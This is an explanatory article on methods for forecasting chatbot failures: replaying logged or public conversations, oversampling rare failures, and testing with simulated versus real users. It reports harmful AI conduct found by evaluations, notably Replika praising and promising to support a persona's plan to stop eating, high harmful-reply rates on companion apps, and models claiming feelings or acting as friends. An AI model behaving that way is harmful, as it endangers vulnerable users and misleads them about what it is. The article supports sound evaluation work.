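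The exclusions affect some kinds of use more than others. Tool-oriented use is under-represented because the replays leave out people such as an accountant who uploads a spreadsheet, and most people who use the model through their employer. Intimate conversations are probably under-represented too, as in the ChatGPT usage study. Casual questions are the least likely to be excluded. Suppose the replays cover 70% of all conversations and find a failure in 1% of them, while the missing 30% fail at a rate of 3%. The true failure rate is then 1.6%, and replaying more of the covered conversations would not reveal the difference.

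Replayed conversations also leave out people who start using the model after its release. Some will come because it can do something new, and old conversations don't contain requests for a feature that didn't exist. Users who gave up on earlier models may also be missing, particularly from a sample of recent traffic.

Existing users also change what they ask. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between models, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay. A developer that does this loses some protection against seasonal effects, such as the surge of tax questions in April.

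### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its makers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

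Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. These results are surprisingly good given that the conversations were up to three years old and came from people who had agreed to publication. An auditor could use WildChat to see roughly which failures are common and which are rare, but should be wary of using it to choose between two similar models.

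Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which graders need to tell an invented fact from an honest mistake. When the researchers withheld the reasoning, the average error for such categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', because all its conversations were with earlier ChatGPT models.

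### What one replayed turn leaves out

A replayed conversation ends with the new model's reply, so it can't show what the user does next. If a man wrote to a chatbot about his divorce, a replay can show that the new model tells him to send an angry message, but not whether he sends it, calms down or asks again. It also can't show a casual user misreading a correct answer or a careful user fixing a bad one.

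A less obvious problem is that the old model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. If it spent an hour calming the man down, the new model joins a calm conversation. In real use, the new model would have written every reply itself and might have made him angrier from the start. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that once a model had claimed to have feelings or a body, or had behaved like a friend, it was more likely to do something similar in its next reply. A replay that includes another model's replies could therefore make such behaviour more or less likely than it would be in real use.

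Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. This is reassuring for the categories they track, because a grader looks for each one in a single reply, but less so for harms that appear only across several replies, such as a user's gradual withdrawal from her friends.

### Failures too rare to appear

A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, a failure in one of every ten million replies would happen about 1,800 times a week.

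Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which a failure is likely, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. They haven't tried this yet. Suppose that a failure occurs in one of every ten million conversations, and that a classifier flags 1% of conversations as risky and these contain 90% of the failures. A developer who replays a million flagged conversations can then expect to see about nine failures. Multiplying that rate by 0.01, the flagged share of all conversations, gives an estimate of 0.9 failures per ten million conversations, close to the true rate of 1.

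The developer would have to screen 100 million conversations to find a million flagged ones. The estimate also depends on the failures that the classifier misses. If the developer replays 100,000 unflagged conversations as a check, it will almost certainly see no failures there and slightly underestimate the rate. If it does see one, the estimate will jump to about 100 failures per ten million conversations, because the sample represents the 99% of traffic that is unflagged. And if a failure depends on an ability that only the new model has, there may be no old conversation to flag.

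### How researchers write and run simulated users

A simulated user can react to each reply, so it can continue where a replay has to stop. The evaluator gives it a persona (a description of the person it should play), a goal, and some rules about style.

In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played users with goals such as planning a trip or recovering from burnout. Its instructions were to write short messages and to avoid flattering the chatbot or using unnatural slang, both of which it had done under earlier versions of the instructions. It held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024. Other models then labelled every reply for human-like behaviours such as expressing empathy or claiming a childhood. Nine of the 14 behaviours studied first appeared in the second turn or later in at least half of the conversations where they occurred, so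 single-question tests would have missed many instances.

The researchers also tried two other personas on GPT-4o, one seeking emotional support and one sceptical and challenging. The frequencies changed, but the ranking of the four broad categories stayed the same. Relationship-building behaviour was the most common, followed in order by claims of inner states, of personhood and of having a body. An evaluator could learn from almost any of these personas which category dominates, but not how often a lonely user would encounter it. The researchers call this test exploratory, and it covered one model.

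They also checked their measure with 1,101 people, who talked to a version of Gemini instructed to show either many or few of the behaviours. People rated the version with many behaviours 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the version with few 3.25. This confirms that the behaviours affect how people see a chatbot, but it doesn't show that real users would prompt them as often as the simulated users did.

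Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, built their personas more carefully. They had language models write descriptions of people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and of a man in the "incel" subculture, whose members blame women for their lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist chose the nine most plausible descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then played each person and, as a check on the portrayals, filled in standard psychological questionnaires in character. Its scores fell in the clinical range for the condition it was portraying.

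Each persona first exchanged about 40 ordinary messages with Replika, because companion apps often treat a new account differently from an established one. It then went through nine scenarios of up to 15 turns, such as planning to skip meals or talking about drinking to cope with memories. A second model scored every message before it was sent, and the simulated user had to rewrite any message that didn't fit the persona or the scenario, up to twice.

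GPT-5 judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. The share was highest for the eating-disorder personas, at 26.6%, and lowest for the anxious ones, at 7.3%. The harmful replies usually sounded supportive. When one persona felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika praised her for taking responsibility and promised to help her keep to the plan. In a repeat of the study on Character.AI, 35.7% of the replies were harmful.

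Juneja and Lomidze chose high-risk personas and subjects for what they describe as a stress test, so the 15.2% doesn't estimate how often Replika harms its users. The total number of exchanges also appears to include the harmless introductory chats, since nine scenarios of 15 turns can't produce the 186 exchanges that each persona had. Without the introductions, the rate would be nearer 18%. The judge is also a weak point. It agreed with human labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges, but if about 15% of those were harmful, labeling every exchange harmless would have given about 85% agreement.

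Two studies with simulated users reached very different results for Replika. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies when a depressed persona was actively considering suicide, but Liao and colleagues, in the comparison of companion apps described earlier, counted 18 harmful behaviours per conversation when the user had a suicide plan. The studies used different personas, judges and definitions of harm, and Replika may have changed in between. An evaluator's view of the app's safety would have depended on which study they ran.

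### Simulated and real users on the same tasks

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that researchers had seldom compared simulated and real users directly. Several have done so since. The medical trial described earlier also compared them, and its simulated patients got much better results than real people did.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of simulated users with people. It used τ-bench, which tests whether an agent serving customers of an airline or a shop makes the right changes in a database. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people on Prolific to play the customers in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

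The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks with the most favourable ones. Testing with those models alone would have understated the failure rate by more than a third, at 22.2% instead of 36.4%. The simulated customers made the agent's work easy by giving their names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, staying polite, and trying another approach instead of complaining when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

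Simulated users behave like careful testers, so an evaluation that relies on them will have the same bias. The real gap may be even larger, because the people in this study were also paid to act a part, and someone who has actually lost a suitcase is likely to be less patient.

Telling the model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more lifelike, but the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. Models were also poor substitutes for human judges, because they generally rated the quality of the conversations higher than the people who took part did.

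Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who spoke standard American English and in 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Simulated users also predicted the second group's results less accurately, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first group. An evaluator who used only simulated customers would not have seen the difference between the groups.

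The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer that changes its simulator between tests of two versions of an agent could mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation overstated the difficulty of hard tasks. On tasks where the agent failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Part of this gap is probably due to chance. An agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts at a task has a 33% chance of failing all five (0.8⁵), so some of these tasks were easier than they looked. Chance is a weaker explanation for the moderately difficult tasks, where the agent succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts but only 39.0% of attempts with people.

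The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which collected 909 conversations in which people used a model for maths tutoring or document writing. Ratings from simulated users given detailed profiles of people's backgrounds and writing styles had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good enough to sort strong assistants from weak ones. However, both tasks have a clear purpose. A rank correlation also does not measure whether the failure rate is right, since simulated users who saw half of the failures that people see with every assistant would still rank the assistants perfectly.

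*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also favours simulators based on real human behaviour over models that only play a role. The researchers trained assistants with simulated users, then tested those assistants with people. Tests with simulators that an assistant hadn't trained with revealed the same kind of weakness as tests with people. A developer that trains an assistant with one simulator should therefore evaluate it with others.

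### Why a description of a person isn't enough

Studies of simulated survey answers suggest that giving simulated users a representative mix of ages, countries and political views would produce caricatures instead of a representative sample.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real people and had them answer questions from two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. The models predicted individual answers no better than a simple table of what people with the same details usually say, and on the international survey they were 11 to 22 percentage points worse than the table. They also exaggerated the differences between groups by a factor of two to four. Among real Americans, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the models' answers it explained up to 67%. Larger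 models did no better than smaller ones.

In Wang's (2026) *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, two small models answered 42 questions as people from 30 European countries. Adding the country's name to a short description raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from about zero to 0.52. Adding income, education, politics and other details did not consistently improve the results. The models could barely predict individual answers. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries estimated a country's level better than any of the simulations did.

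Filling in a survey is different from talking to a chatbot, and neither study tested personas built from people's own words. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of comparing strata with simulated users. If a model plays "an elderly woman with little education" as more helpless than such women are, the evaluation may find a large gap between groups that doesn't exist and miss the problems these women do have.

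### Checking the simulation with people

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing models broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard ones. The developer should report whether the models rank the same with people as with simulated users. A developer that also uses human conversations to improve the simulator should set aside some of them to check the result.

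The number of human conversations a developer needs depends on the size of the difference it wants to confirm. Suppose two models fail in 5% and 15% of simulated conversations. If their failure rates with real users match, about 140 human conversations with each model give an 80% chance of confirming the difference. If the simulated rates are instead 5% and 7%, the developer needs about 2,200 with each, so the simulation has barely reduced the human testing needed.
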